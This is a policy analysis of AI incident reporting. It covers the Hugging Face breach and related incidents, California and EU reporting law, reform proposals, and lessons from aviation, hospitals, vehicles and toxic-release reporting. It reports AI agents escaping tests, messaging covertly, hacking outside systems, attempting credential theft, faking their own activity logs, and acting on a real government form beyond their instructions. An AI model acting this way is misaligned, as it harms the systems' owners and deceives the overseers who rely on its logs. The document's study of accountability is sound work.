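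OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and staff linked the two events the next day. But a team at OpenAI had noticed in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant those messages were.

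OpenAI also notified the European Commission. A spokesman confirmed receipt on 23 July, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*.

### Did the law require a report?

| Law | Reportable event | The Hugging Face breach | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Access to or theft of model weights, causing death or injury | Nobody was hurt | No |
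| California | Harm from a catastrophic risk | An attack without human direction, but far too little damage | No |
| California | Loss of control, causing death or injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt | No |
| California | Deception of the developer that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Some agents faked their logs; the added risk is debatable | Unclear |
| EU | Death or serious harm to health | None known | No |
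| EU | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in EU law | No |
| EU | Breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | No public sign of one | Probably not |
| EU | Serious harm to property or the environment | No physical damage | Probably not |
| EU guidelines and code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | The model was the attacker, not the target | Probably |

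California's deception clause sets several conditions, and Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that the breach met all of them. The evidence of deception grew stronger in August, when METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably does not apply, since OpenAI was testing hacking ability.

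The remaining condition is a material increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this was the hardest to meet, because the breach did limited damage and fell far short of mass injury. One could argue that agents able to escape a test and attack another company without help are themselves evidence of greater risk. Both positions are reasonable, so a developer could defend either conclusion.

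California officials told legislators on 10 August that the breach did not qualify as a reportable incident under SB 53, 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their full reports. A spokesperson for the state's emergency office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair reading of the statute, but it means that an attack OpenAI called a "warning shot" did not have to be reported.

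Read literally, the EU's definition does not fit either. Herbosch (2026) explains why in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group. Lawmakers wrote the four harms for finished AI products, and "property" appears to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice, which OpenAI signed, fill the gap by counting serious cybersecurity breaches. One example in the guidelines is a model copying out its own weights, so Herbosch infers that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. About 700 agents joined the attack, so it would be hard to call the breach minor.

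OpenAI made the link on 20 July and had notified the Commission by 23 July, so it met the code's five-day deadline, if the duty applied at all.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a contained test. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters thinks the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that a Commission official believes the Act can apply if an escape affects the EU market.

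Herbosch offers a narrower argument that the Act covers the incident. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, on 9 July, two days before the agents compromised Hugging Face's servers. Sol's part in the attack could bring the whole incident under the Act, including what the unreleased prototype did. The argument is plausible, but it depends on Sol having been released before the attack. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better case for not reporting the incident to the Commission.

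### Incidents that came out late

On 11 May, AI agents began uploading large numbers of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. Its staff noticed within a day and suspended new sign-ups. CNA's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026) reports that outside researchers traced the packages to OpenAI on 11 September, and that OpenAI confirmed the link. OpenAI described the agents' tasks as "benign", but the researchers found that some of the agents had tried to steal users' credentials.

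According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, the researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never admitted responsibility to them. Willison's *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026) gives two possible explanations if this is true. Either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face breach, or it knew about the attack and chose not to tell the victim.

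Some of the same researchers had already found that OpenAI's agents used a German wiki for software developers as a message board between 11 May and 2 July. They counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki. It would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because a July report would suggest that the duty worked, whereas the Commission would have learned little from one filed after the researchers published.

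Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* later stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The spokesman's on-the-record confirmation is stronger evidence that OpenAI had reported it, at least by then. For RubyGems, the Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report, so there is no such conflict.

In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for Medicare data. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Herbosch notes that, as of October, OpenAI had not said whether it had reported the breach to the European AI Office.

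Anthropic found its first cases by reviewing more than 140,000 past test runs, apparently prompted by the Hugging Face breach. It identified three incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two more episodes, which Anthropic disclosed in October. In one, a model had instructions to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July.

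| Incident | When it happened | When those affected heard from the developer | Total delay | Event to detection | Detection to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | By 21 July | About 10 days | 8 days | 2 days at most |
| Philadelphia tip | July | Early October | 2 to 3 months | About 2 months | A week or two |
| Medicare portal | June | September | About 3 months | – | – |
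| Visa forms | May and August | By October | Up to 5 months for the earliest | – | – |
| RubyGems | From 11 May | Apparently not before researchers published on 11 September | At least 4 months | – | – |

Most of the delay in Philadelphia came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Reporting deadlines don't shorten that delay, because they start when a company discovers the incident. If the false tip had been reportable in California, Anthropic could have taken two months to notice it, another 15 days to report it, and still complied. The 48-hour deadline that state agencies now recommend would have brought the report forward by less than two weeks.

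### What companies, victims and the law revealed

Hugging Face revealed its own breach, and RubyGems announced in May that it was under attack, but neither could name the developer. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, but confirmed its role in the RubyGems attack only after outsiders had identified it. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed its cases, and Meta has also disclosed unauthorised access by its agents.

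Legal reporting duties produced much less information. The EU received notices about the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, but the Commission published neither, and lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to send the Hugging Face notice. California's law is not known to have produced a report on any of these incidents. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators.

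A company that volunteers information can also limit what it shares. OpenAI restricted METR and Redwood to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although its staff had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily gave documents to the European AI Office. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent requests for information. The requests cover topics such as whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

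The disclosed cases are an incomplete count and a poor basis for ranking companies. Anthropic found three incidents because it searched 140,000 runs, while a developer that kept no records would have found none and looked safer. Researchers could trace the RubyGems and wiki incidents because the agents had left thousands of files and edits on public websites. If an agent entered a private network without setting off an alarm, neither its developer nor its victim would have anything to disclose.

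### Government responses

In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. It named no penalty for companies that fail to disclose. Days later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches and other incidents. Until that process exists, developers trying to comply have to guess which incidents they must disclose.

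On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published more precise guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits or oversight measures set by its operator. The incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected, but not if an attacker tricked the agent into acting, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. A control near miss is an event that presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident.

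The new definition addresses Anthropic and Microsoft's March complaint about older federal definitions. It treats the AI system as the source of the incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a computer system or its data is the target. It appears to fit the Hugging Face breach, the visa forms and the Philadelphia tip, even though the last two involved no hacking. It is the American definition that best describes the year's incidents so far, but the document that contains it is voluntary.

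According to the National Law Review's summary of the practices, companies should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through to reach another target. They should then meet any legal reporting duties, and after that voluntarily share incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA. The National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable care, which would give them some weight in negligence cases. The agencies have not yet decided how serious an action must be to count as "significant", and they list severity scores as future work.

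In Executive Order N-9-26, California Governor Newsom asked for a wider definition that would cover losses of control like the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI announced an internal framework in September to speed up its reporting. According to PYMNTS, it argued that the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour. That defence was reasonable in September, but the federal definitions have since weakened it.

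### Simpler triggers and wider coverage

GovAI has proposed detailed fixes for American states and the EU, and LawAI has done so mainly for SB 53. LawAI would base the duty to report on events that a company can observe rather than on difficult judgements. A developer would have to report unauthorised access to the weights of an unreleased model, a model getting round its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, or disruption of critical infrastructure, whether or not anyone was harmed.

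The Hugging Face breach would clearly have qualified, and the rule might have produced a warning before it. If OpenAI had treated what its staff saw in late May as a reportable evasion of controls, its 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen in mid-June, almost a month before the break-in. Writing the report might also have alerted the people who missed the problem in July.

The danger is over-reporting, because small evasions are common in training. OpenAI found that, during one training run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed network settings. If a developer ran a million training sessions a day and an agent got round some control in one of every 10,000, that company alone would file 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year. A state emergency office could not read them all, and it could easily miss the important ones. LawAI's trigger for evading controls needs a minimum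 severity, which it currently lacks. A workable rule might require a prompt report when an agent reaches a system outside the company and a periodic summary of everything else. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic, combined reports for similar reasons.

Near misses raise the same problem more acutely. Both organisations want companies to report them, because a failure that a second safeguard caught can still reveal a weakness. LawAI would also ask developers to report any other event they consider material to public safety or national security. This test would be fairly clear to companies, but one that considered nothing material would have nothing to report, so the burden would fall on the most conscientious. Herbosch would limit near-miss reports in the EU to events that indicate a material increase in risk. That would reduce the number of reports, but it would require the same kind of judgement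 that makes California's deception clause so hard to apply.

The case for covering internal models is stronger. Every incident described here whose setting is known happened during training or testing, and OpenAI never planned to sell the main model in the Hugging Face breach. GovAI would expressly include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. LawAI would attach the duty to the developer instead of the model, so a company large enough to be covered would report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models. LawAI notes that public data does not show whether OpenAI's prototype used more than 10^26 operations, so SB 53 might not have applied to it. This change would add some reports and require careful protection of trade secrets, but it would not penalise candour, because a company could not avoid the duty by keeping a model private or just under the threshold.

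### Evidence and investigation

LawAI proposes requiring developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years, and GovAI wants the law to specify which data they must keep. The federal practices already suggest a list, including time-stamped logs, saved versions of the model and actions that safeguards rejected. These records can be very large, may contain personal information and would be useful to anyone suing the company. But a duty to keep them would apply to companies whether or not they disclose incidents, and without it a developer worried about lawsuits has a reason to delete its logs early.

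LawAI would add a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. This is the only proposal that deals directly with delays like the one in Philadelphia, and it would stop a company from escaping its reporting duty by not looking for incidents. "Reasonable" would need to be defined, perhaps using the federal practices on monitoring.

GovAI also wants agents to be easier to trace to their developers. RubyGems staff saw the attack in May but did not know whom to contact, and the researchers later relied partly on the letters "oai" in package names and author details. A reliable label would have saved months. But labels would work best for agents that stay within their instructions, and some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own records.

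SB 53 gives the emergency office no power to demand more than a short description. LawAI's proposal would let the office compel records and testimony, examine systems with outside experts, and publish its findings. GovAI's proposal would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, followed by plans to fix what went wrong. Either proposal would have let investigators examine the questions that OpenAI kept out of the METR and Redwood review.

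Officials could also penalise candour if they used their investigation powers only against companies that report. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that developers which volunteer information would attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns a breach whose cause the company itself had disclosed, though Hugging Face had made the attack public first. The Commission spread its attention more widely, sending formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers by 1 September, according to ABC Color. An American agency could similarly inspect a sample of developers that had reported nothing.

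### Protection for those who report

The more useful a report is, the more it can hurt the company that writes it. Hoefer points out that a frank account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it would help other developers. The October practices do not address legal privilege, which can keep some internal investigations out of court. A company may therefore have its lawyers run the investigation and write as little as possible for anyone else.

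GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours for early, candid reports. The EU's code already provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Herbosch suggests the AI Office could adopt a weaker form of the immunity used in aviation by treating companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith.

A promise from the reporting authority alone would cover little of a developer's legal exposure. California's lawsuit, for example, relies mainly on laws other than SB 53. LawAI also thinks the main federal computer crime statute arguably applies to these incidents, though prosecutors would face difficult questions about intent. A California agency cannot waive federal prosecution or an Australian patient's claim. The state legislature could at least bar California authorities from basing a fine on a report, while leaving victims free to seek compensation and investigators free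 to find the same facts elsewhere.

The protection should also end once someone else has exposed the incident. Otherwise a company could wait to see whether outsiders noticed and claim immunity only if they did. With this limit, a developer that found something like the RubyGems attack in its logs would have a reason to report it before the researchers did.

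## What incident reporting achieved in aviation, medicine and other fields

Since 1976, US aviation has had a safe harbour for people who report their own mistakes. It grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 in December 1974. The crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

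### Why pilots report to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, can fine pilots and suspend their licences. In 1975 it opened a reporting programme and received no reports in six months, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. The airline pilots' union would not accept the FAA as the recipient of reports and suggested NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to punish anyone. The FAA agreed to pay for the system and let NASA run it, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. *Secret is safe* draws on an interview with Linda Connell, the former director of ASRS.

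Anyone can file a report, though most come from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. The form has a strip at the top for the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that two analysts screen each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter with questions. They remove everything that could identify the people involved, return the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and destroy the original report. If the report describes a hazard, they send an alert to whoever can fix it, such as the FAA or an airport, but NASA cannot order anyone to act.

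The system is therefore confidential but not anonymous, which makes the follow-up calls possible. Pilots soon trusted it. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) reports that over 99 percent of reports in the first three months included the reporter's identity.

Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a person who broke a rule avoids a fine or suspension by reporting to NASA within 10 days, if the violation was inadvertent and the FAA has not found that person in violation during the previous five years. This waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence, and NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached. The FAA can still record a violation if it learns of one from another source, but it cannot use the report as evidence. For example, a pilot who strays from an assigned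 altitude by mistake and reports it three days later could keep flying even if radar data proved the violation.

This offer had little effect on enforcement at first. During the first quarter, the FAA checked 169 cases against NASA's file and found a matching report in only 16, according to Billings and colleagues. People also don't report only to protect themselves, since about 42 percent of reports involve no broken rule, according to AOPA.

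### Many reports but no rates

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually gets more than 10,000. By April 2026 it had collected over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Some results are easy to trace. After pilots complained of blinding glare from the mirrors of a solar power plant in the California desert, NASA issued an alert, and the mirrors were eventually repositioned. Of the first 108 replies to alerts, 70 reported action on the problem, although in 19 of those cases work had begun before the alert arrived. NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

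The number of reports can't be used to calculate accident risk either. Monthly reports rose about 22-fold between the early days and 2023, but flying did not become 22 times as dangerous. Reports fell by 39 percent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. People choose whether to report, and they differ in how much they know about the reporting system and how serious they think an event was. The FAA also warns that most reports are unverified and that the data should not generally be used to identify trends. NASA tried to produce reliable rates by surveying pilots instead. GAO's *Aviation Safety*, a review by Congress's audit office, found that the survey generally followed accepted principles, but the project effectively ended once NASA had passed a version to the pilots' union.

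### Why accidents have a separate system

Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of any accident and of listed serious incidents, such as a failure of the flight controls, under rules published in the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations. The NTSB is independent of the FAA and investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. Even this mandatory system keeps learning from accidents separate from punishment. NTSB investigations have no opposing parties and do not assign blame, according to the rules reproduced by CustomsMobile. Another part of the eCFR bars the use of the board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages.

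Crash investigations and near-miss reports provide different evidence. A crash is almost impossible to hide, but crashes are rare, and the crew may be dead or afraid to admit an error. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* argues that investigators must therefore reconstruct human mistakes from incomplete facts. In a near miss, the crew survives and can explain what it was thinking, but often nobody else knows that anything happened. A government can compel reports of crashes because it will hear of them anyway, but it needs the crew's cooperation to learn about near misses.

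Neither system helps if the authorities do not act on what they learn. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come too close there thousands of times before, according to Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026). A near miss in 2013 had led to a working group, which recommended moving or removing the helicopter route. The FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The NTSB made 50 recommendations after the crash but cannot enforce them, and in July 2026 its chairwoman was still pressing for action on those that remained open.

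The voluntary model has also failed to spread to at least one similar industry. The US railroad regulator copied ASRS and hired NASA to run it, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim (2026) report this in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares nine safety-critical American industries. They attribute aviation's success partly to the FAA's early work with pilots and airlines, which a neutral recipient of reports cannot replace.

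### Hospitals and the harm they miss

American hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, must track medical errors and harm to patients. To test how well they do this, reviewers for the health department's inspector general identified cases of harm in a national sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008, then asked the hospitals for their incident reports on those cases. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012) found that all the hospitals had reporting systems, but the systems had captured only about 14 percent of the harm.

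Hospitals' main explanation was that staff had not thought of the event as something to report, rather than that they feared reporting it. This applied to 61 percent of all the harmful events. In another 25 percent, staff usually reported that kind of event but had not done so this time.

The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in 2025. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that 154 hospitals returned surveys on the 266 harmful events in the sample. Hospitals had missed 49 percent of the events, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16 percent. Unlike the 2012 study, this one also counted events as captured if hospitals found them by means other than staff reports. Most captured events came to light through record reviews (54 percent) or live monitoring (40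 percent), according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The large apparent improvement since 2012 may therefore have come mostly from hospitals getting better at looking for harm, rather than from staff getting better at reporting it.

Narrow definitions of harm again accounted for many of the missed events. Staff did not regard 46 percent of those events as harm because they were known complications or side effects, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Several hospitals required reports only of serious injury or death. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture and made safety improvements after even fewer.

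Hospitals must also report some events to the federal government or a state. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* covers 94 events that hospitals already knew about. This duty applied to 15 of them, but hospitals had reported only five of those. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79. The reporting rate was therefore higher for events that the law covered, at 33 percent against 9 percent, although the sample is small and those events were probably more serious.

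### Automated vehicles and missing mileage

In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles and cars with advanced driver assistance. The order covered crashes in which the system had been in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Companies had one day to report the more serious crashes. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues credit these fast reports with helping the agency identify software faults and issue timely recalls.

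The reports are much less useful for comparing companies. In the first data release, covering July 2021 to mid-May 2022, companies reported 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance, including 273 from Tesla and 90 from Honda. But Tesla had many cars on the road with such a system, and its cars sent it crash data automatically, while other makers often learned of a crash only if a customer complained. The order also did not require companies to report how far their vehicles had driven with the system on, so readers can't calculate crash rates from the reports alone. If one maker has 100 crashes over 50 million miles and another has 20 over 2 million, the first has five times as many crashes but a fifth of the crash rate (2 per million miles against 10).

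In 2025 NHTSA amended the order, extending the one-day deadline to five days and no longer requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose most serious result was a towed car. The changes reduced the burden on companies, but they also mean that a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 does not prove that cars became safer.

Companies can also report a crash on time but leave out the worst part. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the agency and a $500,000 criminal fine. The omission came to light because the robotaxi had recorded video, evidence that hospitals seldom have.

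### Toxic releases and air monitors

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories above a certain size must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for every plant. The law does not require plants to release less, but relies on neighbours, journalists and investors to react to the figures. The economist James Hamilton found in 1995 that companies named in the first figures, published in 1989, lost an average of about $4.1 million each in market value on the day they came out.

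Reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list throughout the period fell by about 46 percent between 1988 and 1999. This is one of the most cited successes of compulsory disclosure. However, companies produced the figures themselves, usually by estimating, because the law did not require them to install monitors. Some early reductions came from new estimation methods. The chemical industry was also running its own safety programme in those years, so any real fall cannot be attributed entirely to the inventory.

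De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with measurements from the EPA's air monitors. Large reported drops did not always coincide with similar drops in measured pollution. This evidence is only suggestive, because the monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and other plants.

They therefore tried a test that doesn't require matching plants to monitors. Under Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with the digit d in many natural data sets is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30 percent start with 1 and fewer than 5 percent start with 9. People who invent or heavily round figures tend to break this pattern. The monitor readings followed it, but the companies' reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not. Crude estimates could explain the mismatch as well as dishonesty could, but in either case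 the reports were least reliable for the chemicals on which companies faced the most pressure.

### Design choices across nine industries

| System | Who reports | To whom | What | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Pilots, controllers and others, by choice | NASA | Hazards and near misses | No rates, and most reports are unverified |
| Accident notification | Aircraft operators | NTSB | Accidents and serious incidents | The harm has usually happened, and the board cannot enforce its advice |
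| Hospital reporting | Staff, then the hospital | The hospital, and for some events the government | Harm to patients | Much of the harm goes unrecorded |
| Automated vehicles | Makers and operators | NHTSA | Crashes | No mileage |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Factories | EPA, which publishes the figures | Yearly releases | Companies estimate their own figures |

Wei and Heim found that reporting systems usually aim either to learn from failures or to hold someone responsible, and rarely do both well. Systems for learning tend to be voluntary and send reports to a body that cannot punish. Systems for accountability tend to be compulsory, cover severe harm and send reports to a regulator. A government that wants both may need two systems, as aviation has.

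Reporting systems that accept near misses provide far more to learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. Collecting reports from several kinds of people also helps. Wei and Heim note that the FAA receives reports of an estimated 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most come through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports in the database and added details to another 7 percent. The reporting rate is probably also high because bird strikes are easy to recognise and embarrass nobody.

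Companies use vague or narrow definitions to avoid reporting. Some American states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the criminals also took the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent, according to research by Kesari cited by Wei and Heim. Requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general also reduced identity theft complaints by about 10 percent. This is some of the best evidence that a reporting duty can reduce harm, and the loophole result suggests that the effect depends on how the duty is worded.

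Gailmard and colleagues recommend that a reporting system for AI start by requiring reports of a narrow set of severe events and accepting voluntary reports of everything else. Narrow criteria keep officials from being overwhelmed by trivial reports, and lawmakers can widen them later, as California has repeatedly done with its data-breach law. The hospital results are a reason for caution, because narrow definitions were a main cause of missed harm there and hospitals volunteered few reports of events they weren't required to report. California's AI incident law has followed a similar course so far, and its threshold is so high that the Hugging Face breach fell below it. Starting with narrow criteria is reasonable only if somebody has the power to widen them and a deadline for doing so.

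Penalties can work in mandatory reporting systems, but fear of lawsuits discourages voluntary reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in court. Some companies keep fewer records because of the same fear, which leaves them less to report.

People also need to see that their reports are used. A nurse whose reports almost never lead to an investigation has little reason to file another. NASA publishes lessons from ASRS in a monthly newsletter that is read more than 1.5 million times a year. NASA's *ASRS*, a 2001 paper on the system's design, treats such feedback as more important than efficient data collection.

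### What carries over to AI

Removing names from incident reports protects a pilot because thousands of other pilots could have made the same mistake. It would do little to protect a frontier AI developer, because if a report describes an agent that broke out of a test of hacking skills and attacked a company that hosts AI models, readers will know whose agent it was. Legal protection therefore matters more than anonymity for AI companies, which is why proposals for an AI safe harbour focus on penalties.

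Anonymity could still help employees of AI developers. A large developer has thousands of employees, so an engineer could report a weak safeguard without being easily identified. But the engineer would mainly fear losing their job, whereas the FAA's waiver protects pilots from the government. Wei and Heim point out that unions help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes but are almost absent from AI. A reporting channel for AI engineers would therefore have to protect them from their employers without union help.

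NASA could promise pilots that the FAA would never see their names, and it has kept that promise for 50 years. The United States has no obvious equivalent of NASA for AI. The October 2026 federal practices name two recipients for voluntary reports, NIST's AI centre and the NSA. NIST's centre is not a regulator, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon reported a jailbreak. The NSA helps decide which models the government reviews. Developers therefore have good reason to wonder where a frank report might end up, and a recipient would need a rule as firm as NASA's against passing reports to officials who can restrict a company's products.

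Participation may be harder to secure in AI than in aviation, because AI developers compete more fiercely over safety-relevant knowledge. A leading developer that stayed out would also leave a much larger gap than a small railroad that did. This is a strong argument for making reports of serious AI incidents compulsory and keeping the voluntary channel for near misses.

AI developers could measure incident rates much better than airlines or hospitals can, because they can record everything an agent does. Anthropic searched more than 140,000 past test runs and found three break-ins, a rate of about two per 100,000 runs. ASRS has never been able to calculate such a rate. A law requiring developers to report the number of runs as well as the number of incidents would avoid the mileage problem in NHTSA's data. The rates would still need careful interpretation, because one developer's run might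 last ten minutes and another's three days, a search finds only what it is designed to find, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own logs.

A single report about an AI model can also be more useful than one from a pilot or a nurse. Investigators who study a tired pilot's error learn about one flight and perhaps a confusing procedure, but a fault in a model exists in every copy of it. If the fault appears once in a million tasks and customers run 50 million tasks a day, it will occur about 50 times a day until the developer fixes it. Safety analysts often wait for a pattern of similar reports, but that would waste time here. NHTSA's experience with vehicle software is a closer guide than ASRS, since one crash report can lead to a recall of every car with the same program. A developer that hosts its own model can correct or withdraw all copies at once, but it cannot recall an open-weight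 model that people have already downloaded, so an early warning to users may be the only remedy.

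## How earlier industries wrote and enforced their own standards

Engineers and companies in several industries wrote rules for themselves long before AI developers proposed to. Some spread around the world, and some probably saved lives. Others did little for safety because companies could sign up to them without changing their practices.

### Internet protocols spread because adopters gained

In the 1970s, computers from different makers could not easily exchange data. In 1977, ISO began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), an official set of protocols, the common rules computers follow to communicate. National delegations negotiated the texts for years, and governments backed the protocols. From August 1990, US agencies had to ask for OSI products when they bought new networks.

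By then many networks already ran TCP/IP, a rival set of protocols that grew out of US military research. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has developed such protocols since 1986. It has no formal membership, and anyone can join its mailing lists. An author posts a draft, which expires after six months unless someone updates it. The chair of the working group judges whether the draft has "rough consensus", meaning that the group has answered every serious objection, even if some objectors remain unsatisfied. To reach the highest grade, a protocol also needs at least two independently written implementations that work together. The computer scientist David Clark summed up the method in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code". Finished standards are free to read.

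The US government dropped its OSI requirement in 1995. TCP/IP won largely because engineers could use it immediately, while parts of OSI existed only as written specifications. The Defense Department also helped TCP/IP by requiring every computer on its research network to switch to it in January 1983 and by paying for a version that universities received with their Unix software.

TCP/IP is a compatibility standard. A network that adopts it can immediately reach every other network that uses it, so each new adopter gives others more reason to join. AI has compatibility standards too. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced support within about five months.

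Safety standards rarely spread this way, because the company that adopts one pays for it while other people get most of the benefit. Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $10 million and prevents $50 million of expected harm, of which only $4 million would have fallen on the developer. Society gains $40 million, but the developer loses $6 million. Even a well-written standard doesn't change these amounts, so the developer needs another reason worth at least $6 million to adopt the measure, such as cheaper insurance or the threat of a fine.

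In 2000, the IETF recommended that network operators block outgoing traffic with forged sender addresses, which attackers use to flood their victims. Luckie and colleagues (2019), in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, found that at least a quarter of the networks they tested still let forged traffic out. The IETF's open process had produced a sound recommendation, but many operators had too little to gain from following it because the filter mostly protects other people's networks.

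### Boiler makers, state law and insurers

The insurer Hartford Steam Boiler counted 450 boiler explosions in the United States in 1905. They killed 383 people, 58 of them at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. After an explosion at another factory in the state, Massachusetts passed a law in 1907 creating a Board of Boiler Rules. Boiler makers, boiler users, insurers and operating engineers each had a seat, and the state's chief inspector chaired the board.

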